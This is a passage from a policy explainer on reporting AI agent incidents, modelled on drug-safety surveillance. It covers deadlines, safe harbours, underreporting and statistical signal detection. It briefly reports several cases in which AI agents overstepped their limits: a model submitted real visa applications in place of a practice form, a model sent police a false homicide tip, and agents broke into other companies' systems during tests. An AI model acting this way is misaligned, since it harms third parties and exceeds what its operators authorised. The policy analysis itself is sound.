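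Drug companies are not allowed to wait like this, because their reporting deadline runs from the first minimal report. They also know where to send it. An agent on the open internet can harm an organisation in any country, and the agent's developer may not know whom to contact there. Governments could solve this contact problem cheaply by publishing an address for such reports and having someone read them.

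Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. The episode would be far too minor to report under SB 53, but Hoefer thinks it closely matches the federal definition of a control incident.

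In July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report it.

Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew. Every fixed deadline in the AI laws starts when the company makes the discovery, so even a 15-day duty that covered the tip would probably have made no difference. In the Medicare case, about a month of the delay came after discovery, and a firm deadline could have removed most of it.

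Medicine has the same gap, because a drug company can't report a reaction it hasn't heard about, however short the deadline. But an agent's developer may already have the evidence in its logs. A duty to search those logs regularly, perhaps as part of the monitoring plans that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, would have helped the Philadelphia police more than a shorter deadline.

### How wide should the duty be?

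These cases have strengthened the argument for wider reporting duties. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms themselves. It treats this as evidence of important gaps, because some jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting.

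It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Including incidents from before release and from internal use would bring AI closer to medicine, where harms in a trial are reportable even though the drug is not yet on sale. It would also make clear that mandatory reporting covers tests such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

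The case for reporting near misses is that the same weakness may cause serious harm next time. The visa applications did no damage because they were incomplete, but a model that swaps a broken practice form for the real one could just as easily swap a practice bank transfer for a real one. For this reason, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but acknowledges that there was no agreed definition.

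GovAI's other recommendations mostly concern what follows a report. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them and share the lessons across the industry. The brief also calls for better ways to trace an agent to its source and for rules on which data developers must keep. In the case of the Philadelphia tip, a developer that kept logs for only 30 days would have none left from July by late September.

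Gailmard and colleagues propose a narrower duty, with mandatory reporting for a limited set of harms and a broad voluntary channel for everything else, because broad duties produce many poor reports. The voluntary channel can also take reports of harms that the legislature did not foresee and so could not list.

Cybersecurity offers some support for their worry. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute told a congressional hearing that CISA was "deluged with information that's not helpful to them", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*. She represents banks, which have to write such reports and have reason to want fewer.

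Agents could generate far more reports than drugs do. If a million office assistants each handled 200 messages and orders a day, and a safeguard blocked something harmful in one of every 10,000 cases, there would be 20,000 near misses a day. Over 250 working days that is about five million, more than twice the number of reports the FDA's drug database receives in a year. Most would repeat the same few failures, so a regulator that read them individually would learn little from the later ones.

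Drug-safety systems handle the volume of reports by varying how soon and in what form they are due, and a similar approach could work for AI agents. A developer might report individually, within days, whenever an agent breaks through a control and reaches an outside party. The developer could report near misses as quarterly totals by type, with full details of a few examples and of any new type. All four incidents above would require individual reports, which would still be few enough for people to read.

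Events in 2026 give some reason to require companies to report such break-ins rather than rely on their goodwill. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. GovAI says that voluntary investigations like this one produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Voluntary reporting suits users and victims better, because they have less to lose by reporting.

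Which companies the duty should cover is also disputed. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law identifies dangerous models by the money and computing power used to train them. An agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where someone uses it. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model can't see what happens on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover every company involved in building and deploying the agent.

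Even the widest of these proposals might miss the kitchen firm's assistant. The assistant isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, and £3,000 a month is too little to count as a catastrophe. It isn't obviously a control incident either, because every order was within the £2,000 limit and the firm had told the assistant to buy supplies. The nearest medical equivalent is a mild but persistent side effect, which a company in the EU must still report to the regulator within 90 days of hearing about it. To cover this kind of harm, an AI law would need to have developers pass on minor complaints from their customers, with a long deadline for doing so.

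### Liability and safe harbours

A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to say as little as possible, or to conclude that the event fell just below the reporting threshold.

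OpenAI's experience may reinforce that advice. On 16 November 2026, after the company had published its report on the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general sued it. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He would probably have investigated such a public breach whatever OpenAI had written, and the victim was another company that could have disclosed the breach itself. A developer is more tempted to stay silent about an incident when no one else knows of it.

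One response is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from certain legal consequences if it reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes shielding developers from liability that results from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages if they participate in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and frank reports.

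US pilots who report a mistake within ten days to NASA's long-running confidential system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it does not stop an injured passenger from suing. A similar rule for AI would suit near misses and episodes like the visa forms, but it would offer much less to a company whose agent had broken into someone else's systems.

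A broader shield would be harder to defend, because a careless developer could escape responsibility by filing a report. A narrower one would keep the report itself out of court but leave the logs and other evidence available to anyone with a claim. Engineers could then write frankly about causes without depriving victims of the facts. The narrower shield would not have removed all of OpenAI's legal risk, since California also alleges that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are.

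Drug companies report without general immunity from liability. The US regulation provides only that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and a company may deny that it did. Patients often sue drug makers, yet companies continue to report, partly because failing to do so is itself a violation. This suggests that AI developers could operate under a clear mandatory duty and a similar no-admission rule. A safe harbour would then be most useful for near misses and borderline cases, where fear of liability would matter most because companies have more discretion.

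Regulators can also get reports from people who don't share the developer's legal worries. The federal practices advise developers to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, but those reports go to the developer. If Philadelphia's police had recognised in July that the tip was a model's work, they could have told a regulator, as Mrs Keller's doctor can, without waiting for Anthropic to find it.

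## Underreporting and how it is corrected

Underreporting, the shortfall between the harms that occur and the harms that people report, makes a count of reports hard to interpret, because the count depends on three quantities at once:

reports = exposure × harm rate × probability of reporting

Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, such as patient-years for a drug or agent-hours for an AI agent. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and the probability of reporting is the share of those harms recorded in the database.

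Suppose that patients take Mrs Keller's blood-pressure tablet for a total of 50,000 patient-years in its first year on sale. Four in every 1,000 suffer a liver injury, and doctors report one injury in ten. The regulator therefore receives 20 reports of 200 injuries. The next year it receives 40, which could happen in several ways:

| What changed | Patient-years | Injuries per 1,000 patient-years | Share reported | Injuries | Reports |
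|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, for comparison | 50,000 | 4 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Twice as much use | 100,000 | 4 | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| Twice the risk | 50,000 | 8 | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| Twice as much reporting | 50,000 | 4 | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| Somewhat more use and reporting | 80,000 | 4 | 12.5% | 320 | 40 |

The tablet has become more dangerous only in the third row, perhaps because of a contaminated batch. A steady count can also mislead, because the regulator would still receive 20 reports if the risk doubled while doctors reported half as often. The database contains only the last column. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) lists underreporting and poor exposure information among the reasons such data cannot establish that a drug caused a harm.

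### How much goes unreported

The usual estimate of underreporting for drugs comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers looked intensively for adverse reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, or about 17 reactions for every report. In the middle half of the studies, the share ranged from 82% to 98%, or from about 6 to 50 reactions for every report.

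Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, though not in every setting. In five general-practice studies, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. In 19 studies of particular pairings of a drug with a serious reaction, it was 85%.

The share of vaccine reactions that gets reported depends heavily on the event, because parents and doctors are far more likely to report a severe reaction than a mild, brief one. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) divided the rate at which people reported an event to VAERS by its rate in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccinations to the health records of about nine million Americans. VAERS captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis,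 a life-threatening allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. Rosenthal and Chen (1995) used the same kind of ratio in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*. They estimated that reports captured 68% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, but less than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

Reporting rates also depend on who is reporting. Guillain-Barré syndrome is a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the Datalink found 6.08 cases per million doses of the 2009 swine flu vaccine. Among men aged 17 to 44, VAERS received 3.35 reports per million doses from the US military and 0.93 from civilians, so it captured about 55% of military cases and 15% of civilian ones. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy may explain the difference, but the two VAERS rates come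 from only five military and eight civilian reports. Their estimate that VAERS captured 64% of cases of the same syndrome after a human papillomavirus vaccine is even less certain, because the Datalink had found only one case and a second would have cut the estimate to 32%.

Even very severe reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis makes the skin detach in sheets and is often fatal, yet Canada's national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

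### Why people do not report

In 1976 the drug-safety researcher W. H. W. Inman listed the attitudes that keep doctors from reporting, which later became known as his "seven deadly sins". Other researchers have since extended the list. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, counted how often each reason appeared in 65 studies of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Most of the reasons would also apply to the kitchen firm's bookkeeper:

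| Reason | Among health professionals | Share of studies | For the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing how to report, or thinking that only serious reactions count | 86% | She has never heard of a place to report AI harms |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest | 85% | Comparing five months of invoices takes a day |
| Complacency | Belief that only safe drugs reach the market | 46% | She assumes that the developer tested the assistant |
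| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | Steel prices may explain everything |
| Insecurity | Belief that nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | She cannot see why the assistant chose a supplier |
| Legal fears | Fear of being drawn into a lawsuit | 29% | Her firm may have to explain why nobody checked the orders |
| Indifference | Belief that one case adds nothing | 28% | Hers is one small firm among thousands |

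The percentages show how many studies mentioned each reason. Among the people surveyed, an average of 38% of respondents cited ignorance, 33% lethargy and 20% legal fears. These averages may be underestimates, since people who ignore reporting forms may well ignore questionnaires about them, and none of the studies described the people who failed to respond.

García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change since their previous review in 2009. Training increases reporting, but the effect wears off, so they recommend repeating the training. Many patients don't know that they can report at all, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*. Those who do report often want to spare other people the same experience.

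### Changes in reporting over time

Trends in reports can mislead analysts because the probability of reporting can change, for example after publicity. After the FDA issued an alert about the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, FDA researchers saw a large increase in reports of muscle breakdown linked to statins, the class that includes cerivastatin. Such an increase is called stimulated reporting.

Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) noted in *Stimulated Reporting* that most earlier evidence for the effect came from one drug or one group of drugs. They looked for it across 43 drugs, comparing the number of reports in the six months before an FDA alert with the number in the six months after. They then repeated the comparison around a sham alert, an arbitrary date 15 months before the real one. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham alerts, and rose by at least 50% after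 seven of each.

Over a full year, reports of the specific harms named in the alerts rose by a median of 59% after the sham dates but fell by 5% after the real ones. Alerts may still change reporting habits, because the study did not adjust for how much each drug was used. If an alert led some doctors to report more and others to stop prescribing the drug, the two effects could cancel out. The sham dates also came earlier in each drug's life, when sales were more likely to be growing. Four of the five authors worked for a company that analyses FDA reports, so they had some interest in finding the data reliable. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that every warning leads to a surge in reports.

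The Weber effect is a proposed pattern in which reports climb for about two years after a drug's launch and then fall as the novelty fades. It does not appear to hold for all drugs, so analysts cannot use it as a general correction for a drug's age. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) examined 62 drugs approved in the United States between 2006 and 2010 and did not find the effect as a general pattern, according to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds*. In the European Union, *Diverging Safety Signals* found it for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

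An early peak in reports can also reflect a real peak in harm. The makers of the arthritis drug iguratimod had to monitor every patient who took it, so the data did not depend on voluntary reports. Adverse reactions were still most common just after launch. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* attributes the later decline to precautions that the company introduced. An analyst who corrected for the early peak as if it were extra reporting would have underestimated the early danger and missed the evidence that the precautions worked.

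Reporting also depends on legal requirements and on what else people are reporting. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* examined German reports on drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in children and attributed an increase between 2017 and 2018 to a law that made companies forward non-serious reports. A decline between 2021 and 2022 may have occurred because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines instead.

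### Estimating the missing cases

The simplest correction is a multiplier. If a validation study finds that doctors report 10% of liver injuries, an analyst with 20 reports multiplies by 10 and estimates 200 injuries. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, derived such a figure for two kinds of eye drops. They compared the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses in spontaneous reports with the number in a study that actively looked for them.

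A multiplier works only if people report at the same rate in the new setting as they did in the validation study. For the same vaccine and age group, 55% of Guillain-Barré syndrome cases were reported in the military but 15% among civilians. Twenty reports would therefore imply about 36 cases in the military and 133 among civilians.

Analysts who don't trust a single figure can use a range. OpenVigil (2014), a tool for analysing drug reports, comes with a warning that people report between one in 100 and one in 10 harms. On that basis the 20 liver reports represent between 200 and 2,000 injuries, or between 4 and 40 per 1,000 patient-years. If similar patients who don't take the tablet suffer one injury per 1,000 patient-years, even the lowest estimate is four times that rate, so the regulator can act without knowing the exact figure. If the comparison rate is 10 per 1,000, the range is consistent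 with both a harmful tablet and a harmless one.

The range has to contain the true reporting rate, and the 76% rate for anaphylaxis is well outside it. The only certain limit is that the rate cannot exceed 100%, so 20 genuine, separate reports mean at least 20 injuries.

Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

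Suppose that users of an office assistant report 60 cases in which it sent confidential information to the wrong person. Auditors search the assistant's logs for the same period and find 50, of which 15 are also among the users' reports. Users therefore reported 15 of the 50 audited cases, or 30%. If they reported 30% of all cases, and that comes to 60, there must be 200 cases in total. In general, if the first source finds n₁ cases, the second finds n₂ and both find m, the estimated total is

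N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The two lists contain 95 different cases between them, so neither source found the other 105. Because so few cases appear on both lists, chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a range of roughly 130 to 260.

The formula assumes that both sources cover the same agents and the same period, that every entry is a real case, and that the auditors match the lists correctly. If they recognise only 10 of the 15 matches, perhaps because users gave vague dates, the estimate rises to 300. The formula also assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more or less likely than any other case to be on the second. The estimate will be too low if auditors use complaints to choose which logs to read, because this inflates the overlap, and too high if they skip cases that users have already reported.

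The method has worked for vaccines. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) used it for intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in infants who had received a rotavirus vaccine. The researchers linked VAERS to two studies covering the same 19 US states and seven months, matching cases by birth date, sex, state, vaccination date and diagnosis date. Among 84 cases they found 35 matches, and estimated that VAERS had captured 47% of the total. From the linked data, they calculated a risk about 23 times normal three to seven days after vaccination, similar to what the two studies had found on their own.

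Intussusception suits capture-recapture because it is distinctive, appears soon after the vaccination and usually brings the child to hospital. Conditions with all these features may be uncommon. *Using multiple sources to improve and measure case ascertainment* reviewed 59 studies run through Britain's surveillance unit for rare childhood diseases. Only six used capture-recapture, and according to the review, the method measures completeness only when its assumptions hold.

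Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because everyone tends to notice a conspicuous case. Suppose the assistant really made 350 disclosures. In 50 of them, it sent a whole customer file to a competitor, which both users and auditors are good at noticing. In the other 300, it left one confidential line in a long attachment, which users and auditors each find only 10% of the time.

| Type of disclosure | True cases | Reported by users | Found by auditors | Found by both | Estimate |
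|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 50 |
| Single line | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 300 |
| All disclosures | 350 | 60 | 50 | 15 | 200 |

The totals match the earlier example, but the estimate of 200 is now 150 too low. The overlap consists mostly of conspicuous cases, which makes both sources look more thorough than they are. Analysing the two types separately gives the right answer, provided the analyst knows which feature makes a case conspicuous. But it leaves so little data for the hidden cases that a fourth match among the single-line disclosures would reduce their estimate from 300 to 225.

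If there were also 500 disclosures that neither source could detect, such as emails whose wording lets a competitor work out a customer's price, the counts would not change and the estimate would still be 200. No overlap method can account for harms that none of its sources can detect, and a third source helps only if it can detect what the first two cannot.

### Unreported harms from AI agents

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share of AI agent harms that people report. The 38.3% of AI cloud incidents that people rather than monitors reported doesn't measure this share, because it excludes incidents that nobody noticed. Applying the 94% figure from medicine to AI agents would also be unwise, because reporting varies greatly even between two groups of young men who received the same vaccine.

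The share is probably low. Mrs Keller knew she was taking a tablet, but the two suppliers that lost the kitchen firm's orders may not know that an AI agent was choosing between them, so they would have no reason to report one. The people affected often have the least chance of noticing a harm. Yet Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers and the firms using their systems may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, in which case detection relies entirely on reports from the people affected.

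People also have little reason to report small losses. If 10,000 firms each overpaid by £3,000 a month and one in 1,000 complained, the developer would receive ten complaints about a monthly loss of £30 million. A single break-in that cost £1 million would probably attract far more attention, so ranking the two problems by number of reports would put the smaller loss first.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from even keeping detailed records of harm. He founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared collection, but eight years later, few do. Many instead keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, which contain much of the same information without describing anything as a harm.

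He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could well make products safer. But if the incidents stay private, the public count will fall even if the harm doesn't.

Volunteers affect public counts too. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard of people who submit reports, which is a sensible way to get more reports but means that a few enthusiasts could noticeably change the totals. If reports of agents breaking into other companies' systems increased after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, the cause could be worse behaviour, closer attention or more agents, and estimates of AI use are too rough to show which. Unequal reporting distorts raw counts, though some statistical tests still work when the inequality is limited.

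A developer that keeps logs can measure underreporting more directly than a drug company can. Suppose an assistant completes a million runs in a month and reviewers read a random 10,000 of them. They find 40 that disclosed confidential information, which suggests about 4,000 disclosures in total. If users reported 120, they reported about 3% of disclosures, or between about 2% and 4% allowing for sampling error. Unlike capture-recapture, this method doesn't require independent sources, because every run has the same known chance of being selected.

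Reviewers also miss some disclosures, and the developer can measure how many by mixing in runs with known faults. If reviewers catch 80% of these, the 40 disclosures they found imply 50 in the sample and 5,000 in the month, and the reporting probability drops to 2.4%. Repeating the exercise every few months, and separately for each type of harm, would show whether complaints rose because the agent caused more harm or because users reported more of it.

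Random review is a poor way to find rare harms. If one run in 100,000 deletes a customer's files, a month with a million runs will have about ten cases, and a random sample of 10,000 runs will usually contain none. The developer would then have to search all the logs for deletions and use capture-recapture to compare the results with users' complaints. McGregor's "incident analogues" could supply the second list, as long as the complaints include a run identifier.

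Neither method would find the kitchen firm's overpayment. Its bookkeeper hasn't complained, and a reviewer who read a day's log would see sensible orders placed with a reliable supplier. The log doesn't contain the lower quotes that competitors would have sent if they hadn't given up. To find the harm, someone would have to use company accounts to compare the firm's costs over several months with those of similar firms that don't use the assistant.

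## Disproportionality analysis: finding a signal in reports alone

A regulator can compare what reports are about without knowing exposure or the probability of reporting. If 2% of the reports on one drug concern liver failure, compared with 0.3% of the reports on all other drugs, that drug deserves a closer look. This comparison is called disproportionality analysis, and drug regulators use it to choose which of their millions of reports to examine first.

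### The two-by-two table

Suppose a public database holds 100,000 reports about AI agents. Of these, 1,000 concern agent A, and 20 of those describe unauthorised payments. The other 99,000 concern other agents, including 300 about unauthorised payments.

| | Unauthorised payment | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other agents | c = 300 | d = 98,700 | 99,000 |
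| Total | 320 | 99,680 | 100,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) takes the share of agent A's reports that concern unauthorised payments and divides it by the same share for the other agents:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 1,000) ÷ (300 / 99,000) = 6.6

Exposure doesn't appear in this formula because it cancels out. If agent A's customers ran it for twice as many hours, the database would hold about twice as many payment reports on it and about twice as many reports of everything else, so the payment share would stay at 2%. The ratio also stays the same if agent A's customers report every kind of problem twice as readily as other people do, but it rises if they are especially ready to report payment problems.

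The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = ad / bc = (20 × 98,700) / (980 × 300) ≈ 6.7

The two ratios are close whenever the event makes up a small part of all reports. One advantage of the ROR is that it fits into a standard regression, so an analyst can adjust it for the patient's age and sex. Liang (2025), in *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, did this for drugs suspected of causing rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, and gives the usual formula for the 95% interval:

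exp[ ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ]

For agent A, ln(ROR) is 1.90 and the square root is 0.233, which gives an interval from about 4.3 to 10.6. More than 90% of the sum under the root comes from 1/a, so almost all the uncertainty comes from having only 20 reports, and collecting more reports on the other agents would barely narrow the interval.

The *information component* (IC) starts from the number of reports to expect if the agent and the event had nothing to do with each other. Agent A accounts for 1% of all reports, so it should have about 1% of the 320 payment reports:

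E = (a + b)(a + c) / N = 1,000 × 320 / 100,000 = 3.2

The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count. An IC of zero means there were as many reports as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected reports. Here the IC is log₂(20 / 3.2), or about 2.6. Many analysts first add 0.5 to both counts, as *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* does, which gives log₂(20.5 / 3.7), or about 2.5. That study's formula gives a lower limit of 1.7, which still corresponds to more than three times as many reports as expected.

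Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed three conditions for deciding when a ratio deserves attention: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance alone would produce, and chance would produce a value of 4 or more roughly 1 time in 20. Agent A easily meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared value of about 84.

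Evans and his co-authors tried the rule on Britain's Yellow Card reports for 15 newly marketed drugs. It picked out 481 drug-event combinations. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably effects of the patients' illnesses, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. Finding known reactions is reassuring in one way, because a method that missed them would be unlikely to find new ones.

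Other analysts use different thresholds. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the common alternatives, such as an ROR interval wholly above 1 or an IC interval wholly above 0. Liang required more than 100 cases. In the ovarian cancer study, a result counted if it passed any one of three tests. Researchers call a result over the threshold a "signal of disproportionate reporting", but it is only a statistical flag. It becomes a signal in the ordinary sense after someone has checked that the reaction is new and read the reports behind it.

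### Small counts and shrinkage

Most drug-event combinations have very few reports, so simple ratios of observed to expected counts are erratic. Suppose the database contains one report of agent C deleting a customer's backups, when 0.05 were expected. The observed count is 20 times the expected count, but it rests on a single report that could be mistaken.

Adding 0.5 to both counts reduces the ratio to 1.5 / 0.55, or about 2.7. The IC is then 1.4, with a lower limit of −2.3, so the lone report is not flagged. If there were 20 reports where one was expected, the raw ratio would again be 20, but the adjusted ratio would be 20.5 / 1.5, or about 13.7. Statisticians call this pull towards 1 *shrinkage*, and it weakens as the evidence grows.

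The 0.5 has a Bayesian justification, which Tan and colleagues set out. Let λ be the true ratio of reports to expected reports for one combination, and suppose that the observed count N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE. Before looking at the count, the analyst assumes that λ is probably somewhere near 1, since most drugs have nothing to do with most events. A convenient way to express this is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, whose mean is α / β. After the count comes in, the best estimate of λ becomes

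(N + α) / (E + β)

Setting both parameters to 0.5 gives a starting mean of 1 and reproduces the adjustment above. In a more extreme example from Tan and colleagues, there is one report where 0.01 were expected, and the adjustment lowers the ratio from 100 to 2.94.

But half a report is an arbitrary amount to add. The *multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker* instead estimates the starting assumption from the database, so it is called an *empirical* Bayes method. It assumes that combinations fall into two groups, a large one with ratios near 1 and a small one with higher ratios, and that each group has its own gamma distribution. It finds the two distributions and the share of combinations in each group that best fit the whole database, then uses them to revise each ratio. The revised ratio is called the *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM). Analysts commonly flag a combination if the lower end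 of the EBGM's 90% interval is at least 2.

Suppose, as an invented starting assumption, that 90% of combinations come from a group centred on 1 (α = β = 4) and 10% from a much more spread-out group with a mean of 5 (α = 1, β = 0.2).

| | Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Chance of belonging to the higher group | EBGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C, deleted backups | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 27% | 1.8 |
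| Agent A, unauthorised payments | 20 | 3.2 | 6.25 | 99% | 6.0 |

Agent C ranks far above agent A by raw ratio but below it by EBGM. Agent A's lower limit is about 4, so it would still raise a flag.

Shrinkage can delay the detection of a real and serious harm, because the first few reports of it look just like the first few mistaken ones. If agent C really does delete backups, the statistics won't show a signal until more customers lose theirs. McBride's letter warned about thalidomide without a disproportionality ratio, and a person reading about the lost backups might also recognize the problem without one. It would therefore be useful for a database of agent harms to have someone read every report of certain severe events, regardless of the statistics.

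### How well the flags match known reactions

Researchers test these methods on cases where the answer is already known. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used 399 pairings of a drug with heart attack, bleeding in the digestive tract, or sudden liver or kidney injury. Earlier work had classed 165 of these as real reactions and 234 as false. In the WHO's VigiBase, which then held 21 million reports, the ROR missed 59 of the real reactions and flagged 17 of the false ones. The IC's results were almost the same, with 60 missed and 16 flagged.

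The choice of reports mattered much more than the choice of formula. Khouri and colleagues repeated the analysis in seven ways, four of which appear here with their results for the ROR:

| Reports compared | Real reactions missed, of 165 | False ones flagged, of 234 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, counting only suspect drugs | 59 | 17 |
| Only drugs in the same therapeutic area | 86 | 39 |
| Only reports from the first five years after approval | 99 | 8 |
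| All reports, including drugs merely taken at the same time | 40 | 88 |

For about 60% of the pairings, at least one analysis raised a flag and at least one did not, so a researcher could often find an analysis to support a favourite conclusion. But real reactions typically raised a flag in five of the seven analyses and false ones in none, so an analyst learns more by running several and reporting them all than by looking for the single best method.

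These error rates look better than they would in daily use, because real reactions made up 41% of the test set. If only 100 of 10,000 pairings were real, then at the rates in the first row the ROR would flag about 64 real reactions and 719 false ones, so only 8% of its flags would be right.

Results from VigiBase were even worse. Initial assessments based on disproportionality alone led to 19 signals out of 1,592 (1.2%), according to *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*. With vigiRank, which also considers the quality and content of the reports, 194 assessments led to six signals (3.1%). The disproportionality results came from an earlier period and six is a small number, so the true improvement may be larger or smaller. With both methods, assessors spent most of their time on combinations that did not become signals.

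The methods do worst on harms that are common even without the drug. Researchers often measure accuracy as the chance that a real reaction gets a higher score than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the gamma-Poisson method in the FDA's data, *An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination* reports 0.68 across four kinds of event, but only 0.58 for heart attacks. *Towards early detection of adverse drug reactions*, with a different set of known reactions, reports 0.78 for anaphylaxis and 0.955 for febrile neutropenia, a fever with a dangerous shortage of white blood cells that often follows chemotherapy. Doctors readily suspect a drug in either of those cases, but a 70-year-old can easily have a heart attack that no drug caused. The kitchen firm's overpayment is more like the heart attack, because firms often overpay for supplies.

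### Why the ratio is not a risk

The PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 6.6 does not mean that agent A is 6.6 times as likely as other agents to make an unauthorised payment. If agent A began to cause every kind of harm ten times as often, it would have 200 payment reports out of 10,000 and the ratio would still be 6.6. If an update instead brought in 9,000 complaints about a slow new interface, the 20 payment reports would be only 0.2% of the total and the ratio would drop to 0.66, even though the agent's payments had not changed. To learn true rates of harm, an analyst has to estimate harm and exposure separately, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) does for AI incidents.

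In Liang's study, reports of muscle breakdown were strongly associated with donepezil, a dementia drug, with an adjusted ROR of 8.90. But in a Canadian study that followed older adults, the odds of being hospitalized with the condition were 2.21 times as high after starting donepezil as after starting either of two similar drugs. The two figures use different comparison groups, so they need not agree. Liang also thinks the 8.90 is probably inflated, because people with dementia often fall and lie immobile, which can itself break down muscle.

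Epidemiologists call this problem *confounding by indication*: the reason for taking a drug is also a cause of the harm. Liang found a similar difficulty with the epilepsy drug levetiracetam, because severe seizures also damage muscle. An agent's task would confound the comparison in the same way. Suppose that agent A does bookkeeping, while most other agents in the database write software or answer mail and have no access to money. Of the 99,000 reports on other agents, 14,500 concern agents that can make payments, and these include 290 of the 300 payment reports. Payment reports therefore make up 2% of the reports on those agents, the same share as for agent A, so the PRR among comparable agents is 1.

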